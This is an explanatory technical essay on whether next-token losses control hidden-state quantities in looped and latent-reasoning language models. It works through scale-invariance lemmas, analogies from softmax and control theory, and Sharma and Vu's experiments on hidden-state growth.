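# Whether training losses control only what the readout exposes, and what follows for latent reasoning in neural networks

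## The claim and the concepts it rests on

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a penalty, called the loss, which depends on the network's outputs. The network also produces many intermediate values between input and output, and the usual loss has no term for them. What determines the intermediate values that the loss does not depend on?

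In June 2026, Sharma and Vu studied a family of language models that run the same layers several times. They argued that training controls what the last step of the calculation exposes, and that a quantity hidden by that step can drift even while the model still computes with it. This has some practical importance because researchers now build models that do part of their reasoning in intermediate values, where nobody can read it as text.

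### Hidden states, readouts and gradients

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The hidden state $h$ is the vector at a given token and stage of computation, and it may have several thousand entries.

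A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it on, an arrangement known as a residual connection:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + f(\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $f$ is the layer's own computation, either attention, which brings in information from other tokens, or a small feed-forward network. The normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, and LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. The position of the normalisation determines whether the vector's scale (its length, as distinct from its direction) carries over from one layer to the next. In the formula above, $f$ takes a normalised copy of $h$ as input, but its output is added to the original $h$, so the scale carries over. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) uses this "pre-norm" arrangement. Other designs normalise the sum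 itself, which resets the scale each time.

After the last layer, the readout computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, usually by applying one more normalisation and then a matrix multiplication. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text.

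A training loss changes a network only through the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To compute the gradient, the chain rule first gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each hidden state, then uses it to find the derivative with respect to the weights that produced that state. If moving a hidden state $h$ along some direction does not change the loss, the derivative along that direction is zero, so training does not adjust any weight to move $h$ that way or to keep it from moving.

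The hidden state may still move along that direction, because the weights keep changing for other reasons and $h$ changes with them. Its values also depend on the weights' random starting points, the architecture, and weight decay (a common rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step). If the loss is not the answer to the opening question, these are the other candidates.

### Latent reasoning and its two main forms

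Many language models reason by chain of thought: they write out intermediate steps as text before the answer. Every step passes through the readout, becomes a token, and re-enters the model as input. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps in hidden states instead. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the bandwidth at roughly 15 bits for a token and 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 entries. These figures measure storage, not how much of it a model uses. The survey also notes that in latent reasoning the intermediate steps lose their token-by-token supervision and no longer correspond to anything a person can read.

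One main form of latent reasoning is the looped language model, a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. The idea goes back to *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the usual stack of distinct layers with a single shared block that repeatedly revises the vector at every position. The block normalises the vector after each addition, so the vector's scale cannot build up from step to step.

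*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, describes Huginn, a larger looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the input tokens into an embedding $e$. A four-layer block then runs in a loop, starting from a random state and computing a new state from $e$ and the previous state on each pass. After the last pass, two closing layers turn the final state into next-token probabilities. With 32 loops, the model is effectively 132 layers deep but stores the weights of only eight.

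During training, the number of loops varies randomly between sequences, and the loss applies only to the output after the final loop (terminal-only loss). To save memory, the training procedure backpropagates through only the last eight loops. The block ends with an RMSNorm, which rescales the state to a standard size after every loop. This rescaling between loops is called loop-boundary normalisation.

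*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a looped language model released in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro takes the opposite approach to the loss, applying the readout after every loop and computing a next-token loss on each prediction (per-loop loss). A small learned component, the exit gate, estimates the probability of stopping at each loop, and these probabilities weight the losses. This lets the model answer early when a token is easy. Ouro was trained with four loops (its trained loop count), but the architecture allows a user to run more.

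The other main form leaves the network's depth unchanged and feeds hidden states back along the sequence. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called Coconut. A special marker switches the model into a latent mode, in which the last hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next, in place of a written token's embedding. Each vector passed on this way is a latent thought. A second marker ends the latent mode, and the model returns to text.

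Training starts from examples with written reasoning. At stage $k$, latent thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, and the loss covers only the text that remains. By the end of this curriculum no written steps remain, so the loss covers only the answer, which is called answer-only supervision. Hao and colleagues point out that the objective rewards a latent thought only for helping to predict the text that follows, not for summarising the written step it replaced.

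*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback of hidden states and drops the curriculum. The same model serves as teacher, reading the question with the full written reasoning, and as student, producing six latent thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer at a single token, the colon of "The answer is:". Because this token comes after the latent thoughts, the thoughts still have no targets of their own. Training that gives each thought its own target or loss is called step supervision. Looped models can also be trained this way, and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) contrasts one such model with the answer-only curricula of the Coconut line.

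Some hybrid models feed back a weighted mixture of vocabulary embeddings instead of the hidden state. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) separates these from Coconut and CODI. The distinction matters here because the readout produces the mixture's weights, so anything the readout hides is left out of the mixture but remains in a raw hidden state. Names for the main forms are less settled. Chen calls looping "vertical" and Coconut "horizontal", while the survey classes explicit feedback of hidden states as vertical, so the plainer terms "looped" and "latent thought" are safer.

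### Two jobs for one vector

In an ordinary transformer, only the readout uses the last hidden state at a token, turning it into scores. The state affects later computation only through the resulting token. Looping adds a second use. In Ouro, the state after loop 2 goes to the readout, which produces a prediction, and also back into the block as the starting point of loop 3. These two uses need not depend on the same features of the state. Under terminal-only loss, the intermediate states serve only as input to further computation during training. The same is true of Coconut's latent thoughts, for which Hao and colleagues leave the next-token prediction undefined.

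A direction in the hidden state is *visible* to a loss if the loss, computed through its own readout, has a non-zero derivative along that direction. Visibility therefore depends on both the loss and the readout. For example, the scale of the hidden state is invisible through a readout that begins by normalising, but becomes visible if the designer removes the normalisation. A direction is *active* if the network carries it forward and changes it in later computation.

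Suppose a judge tastes one sourdough loaf a day, and the baker keeps a jar of starter going from each day to the next. The sourness of the starter is visible and active, because the judge tastes it in today's bread and the jar carries it into tomorrow's. Salt on the crust is visible but inactive, because it affects the judge's verdict but doesn't carry over into the next loaf. The pattern on the paper bag is neither visible nor active in this sense, because it affects neither the taste of the bread nor the starter.

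In a pre-norm loop, the length of the hidden state $h$ does not affect the current output, because $h$ is normalized before the readout. But the length does affect how $h$ changes in later steps. The size of each update does not grow with the length of $h$, so the longer $h$ is, the less any one update can change its direction.

A second pair of terms is *control* and *influence*. A loss controls a variable if it pushes the variable towards particular values, and influences it if training merely changes it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature and influences its humidity. Heating predictably dries the air, but the thermostat doesn't correct the humidity when it strays. Similarly, training influences nearly every hidden value in a network, because a change to one weight shifts everything computed downstream of it. It is therefore poor evidence of control that a hidden variable moved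 during training, or even that it ends up in the same range on every run. Better evidence would be that the loss pushes the variable back after something has disturbed it.

### Three strengths of the claim

Sharma and Vu claim that applying next-token loss after every loop controls the variables that the readout exposes, but does not by itself control every variable that is active in the loop. Per-loop loss is the interesting case because grading every loop looks like thorough supervision. They use "readout blind spot" for a variable that is active in the loop but invisible to every loss applied. Their worked example is scale, which they studied in small looped models without loop-boundary normalisation. Their argument covers only the immediate signal through each readout, and they do not rule out gradients that arrive through later loops.

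That reservation marks the border between a weaker claim and a stronger one. Take a model with two loops, where $h_2 = F(h_1)$ and each state has its own loss, $L_1$ and $L_2$. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the first state is

$$\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial h_1} + \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_1}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial h_2}$$

The weakest claim, which concerns only the left-hand term, is that a loss gives no direct gradient along a hidden direction. This follows from calculus, and the proof is short for readouts that ignore scale.

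A stronger claim is that training as a whole fails to control the hidden direction. To assess this claim, we must also consider the term on the right. The scale of $h_1$ affects how far the next loop can turn the state, and the turn affects the second prediction, so some gradient may reach the scale of $h_1$. We can't tell from the formula whether that gradient is strong and consistent enough to hold the scale in any particular range, or what weight decay and the starting weights will do.

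Coconut shows how much these two claims can differ. A latent thought has no loss of its own, so the left-hand term is absent for the entire vector, not just for one direction in it. Shen and colleagues say that training on the answer alone gives the continuous thoughts no supervision. Hao and colleagues stress that the thoughts are fully differentiable, and their method relies on the gradient that flows back through them from later text. Both descriptions are correct, since training affects latent thoughts through this gradient even though no loss applies to them directly.

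The strongest claim is that hidden reasoning as a whole goes unconstrained. It does not follow from the other two. Scale is a single quantity in a vector with thousands of entries, and it could go uncontrolled while the loss shaped everything else. A loss on the answer can also shape any reasoning that affects the answer. It does not fix the form that reasoning takes, since quite different internal processes may produce the same output and so receive the same loss. Some of the literature's wording can cause confusion on this point. When Hao and colleagues write of an "unconstrained latent space", they mean that the reasoning does not have to use words, and they are making no claim about what the loss can control.

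The claim about direct gradients can be proved mathematically under stated conditions. The claim about control needs experiments, and the experimental evidence is somewhat disputed. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) argues that growing scale does not explain the failures it examines. For the broader claim about hidden reasoning, Sharma and Vu leave variables other than scale to future work. Coconut and CODI both normalise a latent thought before feeding it back, which leaves its scale little room to drift at that point. If training fails to control their latent thoughts, the failure must therefore involve some property other than scale.

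## The mathematical argument and its limits

Sharma and Vu (2026) base their argument in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* on two short lemmas. The first shows that if the readout ignores the hidden state's scale, the loss has zero derivative in the direction of the hidden state. The second shows that a pre-norm loop still keeps changing that scale. Both proofs need little more than the chain rule and Pythagoras' theorem. Their implications for a whole training run are much harder to determine, since later losses, weight decay and the optimiser all act on the same weights.

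### A readout that ignores scale

Let $H$ be the hidden state at the end of a loop, and let $r$ be the part of the readout that comes before the output matrix $W$. Suppose $r$ does not depend on the scale of $H$, so $r(\alpha H) = r(H)$ for every positive $\alpha$. The loss at this loop is $L(H) = \text{CE}(W r(H), y)$, where CE is the next-token loss and $y$ is the actual next token.

Now stretch the hidden state by a factor $e^t$ and define $\varphi(t) = L(e^t H)$. The readout returns the same vector for every $t$, so $\varphi$ is constant and its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at $t = 0$ equals the dot product of the gradient with $H$. Therefore

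$$\nabla_H L \cdot H = 0$$

In other words, the gradient is always perpendicular to the hidden state.

Take $H = (3, 4)$ and a readout that begins with RMSNorm. The root-mean-square of the entries is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so the normalised vector is about $(0.85, 1.13)$. Doubling the state to $(6, 8)$ doubles the root-mean-square to 7.07 and gives $(0.85, 1.13)$ again. If these two entries are the scores for a two-word vocabulary, softmax gives probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. When the second word occurs, the loss is 0.56 for both states.

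The gradient at $(3, 4)$ is $0.034 \times (4, -3)$. Its dot product with $(3, 4)$ is zero, because $4 \times 3 - 3 \times 4 = 0$. At $(6, 8)$ the gradient points the same way but is half as long, since a given displacement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Scaling the vector up therefore leaves the loss unchanged but weakens the gradient along the directions that do affect the loss.

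The lemma proves that the derivative along $H$ is zero at every $H$, so every scale gives the same loss. A zero derivative at a single point would prove much less. For example, $x^2$ has zero derivative at $x = 0$, yet minimising it drives $x$ to 0.

Real normalisers satisfy the condition only approximately, because they add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves a radial derivative of order $\epsilon/s^2$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square of $H$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $s = 3.54$, the derivative is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Normalisers also work on each token separately, so every token's hidden state has its own hidden direction.

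LayerNorm hides one more direction, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the entries. The residual connections carry that constant forward, but if every layer in the loop also begins with LayerNorm, no later computation depends on it. The second lemma shows that this does not hold for scale.

### What the loop does with scale

Write $H = su$, where $s$ is the scale and $u$ is the same vector rescaled to a root-mean-square of 1. (Measured this way, the scale is the vector's length divided by the square root of its number of entries.) One pass through a pre-norm block computes

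$$F(H) = H + B(\text{Norm}(H))$$

where $B$ stands for the block's own computation. The normaliser removes $s$, so the update depends only on $u$; call it $b(u)$. Split it into a radial part $a\,u$, which points along the state, and a perpendicular part $b_\perp$. The new state is then $(s + a)u + b_\perp$, and by Pythagoras its scale is

$$\sqrt{(s+a)^2 + \|b_\perp\|^2} \;\approx\; s + a$$

when $s$ is large, with $\|\cdot\|$ again meaning root-mean-square. Dividing the new state by its new scale gives the new direction:

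$$u_{\text{new}} \approx u + \frac{b_\perp}{s}$$

The scale grows by the radial part of the update, while the direction moves by the perpendicular part divided by the scale.

For example, relative to the direction of $(3, 4)$, the update $(1.98, 0.28)$ has radial and perpendicular parts that each have a length of about 1.41.

| Scale before | State before | State after | Scale after | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
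| 1 | (0.85, 1.13) | (2.83, 1.41) | 2.24 | 26.6° |
| 100 | (84.85, 113.14) | (86.83, 113.42) | 101.00 | 0.57° |

The same update adds roughly 1 to the scale in both rows, but it rotates the longer state by an angle 47 times smaller. A model whose hidden states have grown very long can therefore run more loops without changing its prediction much.

The lemma does not guarantee that the scale grows, because the radial part $a$ depends on the learned weights and may be negative or change sign from loop to loop. Sharma and Vu therefore call their result "a local mechanism, not an unconditional theorem of explosion". With fixed weights and a steady, positive $a$, the scale grows linearly with the number of loops, not exponentially.

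The lemma takes the weights as given and describes motion from loop to loop. It does not explain why training would produce weights with large radial updates. This gap matters for interpreting experiments, because a model trained with four loops can reach an enormous scale in those loops only if its updates are enormous, and training sets their size.

### An older case: the constant that softmax ignores

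Even a readout with no normaliser discards some information, because it ends in softmax, which gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every score (logit). Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, so the logits $(2, 1, 0)$ give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logits $(12, 11, 10)$ give the same probabilities, because each exponential and the sum are larger by the same factor of $e^{10}$.

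The gradient shows the same thing. The derivative of next-token loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the token that occurs and 0 elsewhere. Both vectors sum to 1, so the gradient sums to 0. If the first token occurs, the gradient is $(-0.335, 0.245, 0.090)$, and a descent step on the logits raises the first and lowers the other two without changing their average.

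The standard repair is z-loss, an extra penalty on the logarithm of the softmax sum:

$$L_z = \lambda (\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 2.41 for the small logits and 12.41 for the large ones. With the customary $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the z-loss penalty rises from about 0.0006 to 0.0154, so the total loss now depends on the common shift. In *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, Bum Jun Kim (2026) derives that, along a common shift of all logits, the derivative of next-token loss is zero, while that of z-loss is $2\lambda \log Z$, which grows in magnitude as $\log Z$ moves away from zero.

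A variable that cannot alter the probabilities in exact arithmetic may still need correcting, because computers round. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 0.091. Such an error is realistic because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, cannot represent fractional values between 128 and 256.

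Stollenwerk and colleagues also point out that z-loss constrains logits unevenly, since a single logit can fall towards minus infinity and hardly change $Z$. Nor does the penalty bring the average logit to zero. They instead subtract the mean row of the output matrix from every row after each training step. In exact arithmetic, this removes the hidden variable without adding a loss term or changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients. Designers of looped models can similarly either penalise the scale or reset it between loops.

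In models of 16 to 221 million parameters, runs with z-loss occasionally diverged at the highest learning rates, while runs with centring showed no significant instability. Weight decay alone helped only a little. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) had reported somewhat better results for z-loss, which resolved the divergence, and for weight decay, which mitigated it in the larger models tested.

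### Another older case: a cost that omits an unstable state

Control engineers have known a version of this problem for decades. In linear-quadratic control, a designer chooses an input $u$ at every time step to minimise a running total of squared states and inputs. Consider a system with two states, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

$$x_1' = 0.5\,x_1 + u, \qquad x_2' = 1.1\,x_2 + u, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_1^2 + u^2$$

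Without any input, $x_1$ halves at every step and $x_2$ grows by 10%. The cost does not contain $x_2$, and $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, so the optimal policy ignores $x_2$ and sets $u \approx -0.27\,x_1$. If $x_1$ starts at 0 and $x_2$ at 1, the optimal input is zero at every step and the total cost is zero, but after 50 steps $x_2$ has reached $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. The University of Washington's *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* gives a simpler example, in which $x' = 2x + u$ and the cost contains only $u^2$. The optimal input is again zero, so the state doubles at every step.

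If $x_2$ kept growing at its own rate, adding $q x_2^2$ to the cost would make the total cost grow without bound for any positive $q$, however small. Some policies bring both states to rest at a finite cost, because the input reaches both and they respond at different rates. The optimal policy must therefore stop $x_2$ from growing.

The optimal policy changes abruptly at $q = 0$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches $u \approx -0.18\,x_1 - 0.28\,x_2$, under which the slowest-decaying part of the motion shrinks by about 9% per step. But at exactly $q = 0$, the optimal policy ignores $x_2$ again. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2017) treats this limit in general and uses it to find the optimal policy among those that keep the system stable.

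The general condition is called detectability. It applies to a system $x' = Ax + Bu$ whose cost depends on the state only through $Cx$. A state is unobservable if it does not affect $Cx$ now or at any later step. Detectability requires every unobservable part of the system to decay to zero on its own. For example, an omitted $x_2$ that shrank by 10% per step would do no harm.

*Local Solutions of the Dynamic Programming Equations* states the theorem in discrete time. If some input policy can stabilise the system, and the system is detectable through the cost, the optimal feedback stabilises it. KTH's *Infinite-horizon LQR* assumes the stricter condition of observability and explains that the cost then takes all states into account. Without detectability, a stabilising solution may exist but have a higher cost than one that does not stabilise the system. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario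 Approach* (2020) tested several design methods on a system whose cost covered only one of its two states. In 8 of 100 trials, one method returned a cost-optimal solution that did not stabilise the system.

The hidden part can involve several variables at once. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) includes a system whose cost depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$, so the direction $(1, -1)$ is hidden. Scale, which is also hidden, is a property of the whole vector.

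But control theory also shows a gap in the argument about looped models, because a state with no term in the cost can still affect the cost through another state. Observability in a two-state system depends on $C$ and $CA$, where $CA$ describes how the current state affects the cost at the next step. In the example above, $C = (1, 0)$ and $CA = (0.5, 0)$, so $x_2$ appears in neither. If the first equation is changed to $x_1' = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 + u$, $CA$ becomes $(0.5, 0.01)$. The cost still has no term for $x_2$, but $x_2$ is now observable through its effect on $x_1$, and the optimal policy stabilises both.

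The visibility lemma corresponds to looking only at $C$. Scale in a looped model is more like the coupled $x_2$, because later losses may still depend on it through changes in the state's direction.

However, the theorem cannot settle the question for looped models. It assumes an infinitely long run, in which any uncontrolled growth incurs an infinite penalty, but a looped model may train with four loops. It also assumes that the coupling between the states is fixed, but in a pre-norm loop the coupling weakens as the scale grows.

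### How training can still reach a hidden variable

We can estimate the strength of that coupling from how the scale $s_k$ at loop $k$ affects the loss $t$ loops later. Over those $t$ loops, the state's direction turns $t$ times, each time by $b_\perp/s$, where $s$ is the scale at that loop. If $s_k$ is already large, raising it by 1% raises the scales in the following loops by about 1%, so each turn shrinks by about 1%.

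Let $M$ be the largest perpendicular update in these loops. The rise then changes each turn by at most 1% of $M/s_k$, and all $t$ turns together by at most 1% of $tM/s_k$. Let $G$ be the most that the later loss can change per unit of movement in the direction. Multiplying these together gives Sharma and Vu's bound:

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{k+t}}{\partial \log s_k}\right| \;\lesssim\; \frac{Ct}{s_k}$$

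The constant $C$ combines $G$, $M$ and the effect of early changes in direction on later updates. If $C = 1$ and the loss is computed three loops later, a 1% rise in scale changes the loss by at most 0.003 when the scale is 10, and by at most 0.00003 when the scale is 1,000.

The derivation assumes that the updates stay bounded and vary smoothly with direction, and that the loop does not amplify small disturbances. Sharma and Vu offer the result as "an explanatory estimate rather than a global-training theorem". The assumption of bounded updates is the most questionable, because if training enlarges the updates in proportion to the scale, $C$ grows with $s_k$ and the signal need not weaken.

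The bound also doesn't determine the sign of the gradient on the scale. A smaller scale lowers the loss when further turning improves later predictions, but a larger scale lowers it when further turning would worsen an already good prediction, because a larger scale freezes the direction. Gradients from later loops could therefore push the scale up as easily as hold it down.

Later losses also cannot constrain the overall scale of the hidden states. Suppose that, in a pre-norm looped model with normalised readouts, we multiply the input embeddings and the final matrix and bias of each attention and feed-forward layer by a factor $c$. Every hidden state becomes $c$ times as long, but its normalised copy stays exactly the same, and so does every prediction at every loop. (This ignores $\epsilon$ and requires that the model does not reuse its input embeddings as the output matrix.) Next-token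 losses can thus constrain the scale at one loop only relative to the scale at another or to the size of the updates.

Physicists call such a change a gauge symmetry, meaning that it alters a system's internal description but nothing measurable. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai, 2024) applies the term to neural networks. One of its examples is a unit with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into the unit and halving the weights coming out doubles the unit's internal value but leaves the network's output the same.

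Weight decay breaks such ties because it penalises the weights directly. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 4, one outgoing weight of 1 and no bias. The squares of these weights sum to 17. Weights of 2 and 2 have the same product, and so the same effect on the output, but their squares sum to 8. Weight decay will gradually move the unit towards the balanced pair, although the loss is the same for both. In the rescaling of a looped model, weight decay pushes towards a smaller $c$, and so shorter hidden states.

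*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Taeyoung Kim, 2026) works out how fast this happens in linear models trained with momentum. Along directions in weight space that do not affect the training loss, weight decay is the only restoring force. Without it, a weight that starts in the wrong place settles at some finite value.

With learning rate $\eta$, decay strength $\lambda$ and momentum $\beta$, the hidden component shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ per step if the decay passes through the momentum, and by $\eta\lambda$ if it acts on the weights directly. For $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.9$, halving the component takes about 700 steps in the first case and 7,000 in the second.

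Sharma and Vu trained with AdamW, which applies decay directly to the weights, at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.01. Kim's theorems don't cover adaptive optimisers of this type, but the decay step is a simple multiplication. A weight changed only by decay would lose 0.0003% per step and take about 230,000 steps to halve. The smaller model trained for roughly 50,000 steps, in four passes over a corpus of about 100 million words, which is enough for decay to remove about 14% of such a weight. Decay was therefore weak, and even modest updates in the other direction could overcome it.

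**The optimiser.** A variable can move even when its gradient is zero. The gradient for the output matrix, which has one row per token, sums to zero across the rows, so plain gradient descent never moves the average row. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Dividing each entry of the earlier softmax gradient, $(-0.335, 0.245, 0.090)$, by its own size gives $(-1, 1, 1)$, which no longer sums to zero. Adam can therefore make the average row drift, which changes the average logit.

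In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied what this drift does over long training runs. They trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, at a deliberately high learning rate and without weight decay. Runs that stored the output layer's weights in 16 bits diverged first, and runs that stored them in 32 bits but computed in 16 diverged later. Runs with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable on all five random seeds, although their logits also grew.

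Adding z-loss, centring the output matrix, and switching that one layer from Adam to gradient descent with momentum each prevented the divergence. Chen and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to instabilities at ordinary learning rates in larger models.

Next-token loss did not depend on the average logit in any of these runs. The optimiser and the arithmetic determined whether the average stayed constant, drifted harmlessly or ruined the model. So when a hidden variable drifts in another network, the loss's insensitivity to it explains why nothing opposed the drift, but something else may have caused it.

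**Shared weights.** The same weights usually produce both the visible and the hidden parts of an update. Suppose a single weight $m$ multiplies the update from the table above, so that the radial and perpendicular parts both equal $m$, and suppose the loss falls if the state turns by about 5 degrees. At a scale of 100, this turn requires an $m$ of about 10, which also increases the scale by about 10. At a scale of 1,000, it requires an $m$ of about 100, which increases the scale by about 100.

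The gradient that raises $m$ comes entirely from the turn, and the growth in scale is a side effect. The process can reinforce itself, because longer states need larger updates to turn them, and larger updates with a positive radial part make the states longer. This is one possible explanation for why training would produce large radial updates, which the activity lemma left open.

A real block has many weights and could learn to change the state's direction without increasing its length, but the loss at that loop does not directly train it to do so. Shared weights let the loss influence scale without controlling it. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly training on visible outputs affects hidden variables in practice.

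### What the lemmas prove

Some of these results are exact and others only approximate. In exact arithmetic, adding a constant to all logits or rescaling a whole looped model by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so more data or longer training with the same loss can't control a variable of this kind. One loop's scale does usually affect later losses, but only weakly. This weak effect may be enough to control the scale if nothing opposes it and training runs for long enough, as the control example with a tiny $q$ suggests. It may also be far too weak to matter when shared weights push the scale the other way.

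Taeyoung Kim warns against inferring an exact symmetry from a first-order result. A direction in weight space may have no first-order effect on the training predictions at one setting of the weights, yet still change them once the weights have moved some distance along it. An exact symmetry requires the predictions to stay the same for the whole distance.

Kim also distinguishes directions that leave a network's predictions unchanged on all inputs from those that leave them unchanged only on the training data. Directions of the second kind are hidden from the training loss but can still change what the network does with new inputs. In Kim's account, grokking, the slow rise in test performance long after the training loss has converged, happens along these directions.

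The mathematics proves only the weakest of the three versions of the claim, that the loss gives no direct gradient along the hidden direction. The proof covers every loop and any number of losses, as long as all the losses pass through a readout that ignores scale.

The argument does not prove the stronger claim that training as a whole fails to control scale. That claim requires radial updates to stay positive, later losses to be too weak or push the wrong way, and weight decay to be too slow to compensate. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular trained model. The rescaling symmetry does prove a narrower version of the claim, that next-token losses alone cannot favour one overall scale over another. But scale may stay near its starting value even if no loss controls it.

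The lemmas concern only scale, so they do not support the strongest claim, that training leaves hidden reasoning as a whole unconstrained. Reasoning that changes a later prediction is observable, in the control-theory sense, through the loss on that prediction, at least for training inputs.

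## Experiments on hidden-state size in looped language models

Sharma and Vu tested their argument on looped models small enough to train many times. The models had 44 or 129 million parameters and ran the same block four times per token. Sharma and Vu trained the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. None of the models had loop-boundary normalisation.

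Sharma and Vu applied the next-token loss either after every loop or only after the last. The readout either began with RMSNorm or was "raw", meaning that it multiplied the hidden state by the output matrix without normalizing it first. They trained all four combinations at both sizes, with three random seeds each. If frequent supervision is enough to control the hidden state's scale, per-loop loss should keep it down with either readout. But if the loss has to depend on scale, whether the scale stays down should depend on the readout.

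A raw readout changes more than the visibility of scale, so Sharma and Vu also trained models with a norm penalty. These keep the normalised readouts and add a term to the loss:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\,\|H_k\|_{\text{rms}}^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of loops, $H_k$ is the state after loop $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The term depends only on scale. Another control, final-only normalisation, uses raw readouts after the first three loops and a normalised readout after the fourth.

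### How long the hidden states became

With per-loop loss and normalised readouts, the final hidden state reached an average length of 39,207 in the 44M models and 56,051 in the 129M models. Raw readouts kept the average in the tens. The norm penalty brought it to between 17 and 27, even though the readout still ignored scale. (These are ordinary lengths, not root-mean-square scales.)

The table below gives lengths for individual tokens, from one seed, alongside perplexities on part of the validation text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

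| Model | Loss | Readout | Mean length | Median length | 99th percentile | Perplexity, 1 loop | Perplexity, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | Terminal-only | Normalised | 5,644 | 5,493 | 8,768 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 5.04 |
| 44M | Terminal-only | Raw | 12 | 6 | 44 | $6.9 \times 10^{16}$ | 4.97 |
| 44M | Per-loop | Normalised | 63,347 | 2,986 | 342,685 | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| 44M | Per-loop | Raw | 42 | 8 | 150 | 5.14 | 4.94 |
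| 129M | Terminal-only | Normalised | 5,888 | 5,805 | 10,636 | 250 | 4.66 |
| 129M | Terminal-only | Raw | 21 | 9 | 69 | $4.7 \times 10^{12}$ | 4.71 |
| 129M | Per-loop | Normalised | 26,426 | 2,132 | 124,507 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| 129M | Per-loop | Raw | 71 | 10 | 259 | 4.68 | 4.55 |

The means do not show how much state size varied between tokens. In the 44M model with per-loop loss and normalised readouts, half the tokens had states shorter than about 3,000, but the longest 1% exceeded 340,000 and pulled the mean up to 63,347. Under terminal-only loss, the drift was much more even across tokens, and the 99th percentile was less than twice the median.

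Per-loop loss made the mean drift 4 to 11 times larger but cut the median drift by roughly half or more. It therefore made the typical hidden state smaller, while the hidden states of a minority of tokens grew disproportionately.

This tail also makes the averages unstable from seed to seed. At 44M, the seed in the table has a mean of 63,347, while the average over three seeds is 39,207, so the other two must average about 27,000. At 129M, the seed in the table has a mean of 26,426 and the other two average about 71,000. These estimates are rough because the samples of text may differ. With this much spread, three seeds are too few to show whether drift gets worse in larger models, but they are enough to show the gap between normalised and raw readouts, which is a factor of several hundred and appears in every condition.

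### Checks on the mechanism

Sharma and Vu measured the share of the gradient at the final state that lies along the state itself (the radial direction). The share was effectively zero with normalised readouts, between 4 and 8 billionths, and between 5% and 7% with raw readouts. This confirms the visibility lemma in trained models, although any readout that begins with RMSNorm must give a near-zero share. The measurement covers only the final loop, so it does not show how much gradient reaches the scale of earlier states through later predictions.

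The radial part of the updates provides a more informative check, because the activity lemma doesn't determine its size. Sharma and Vu measured it by running the trained models far past four loops and averaging the updates from loop 10 onwards. In the 44M model with per-loop loss and normalised readouts, the radial part was about 258, so the lemma predicts that the root-mean-square scale rises by about 258 per loop. The same model with raw readouts had a radial part of 0.27. Training did produce very large updates when the readout removed scale, but the measurement doesn't show why.

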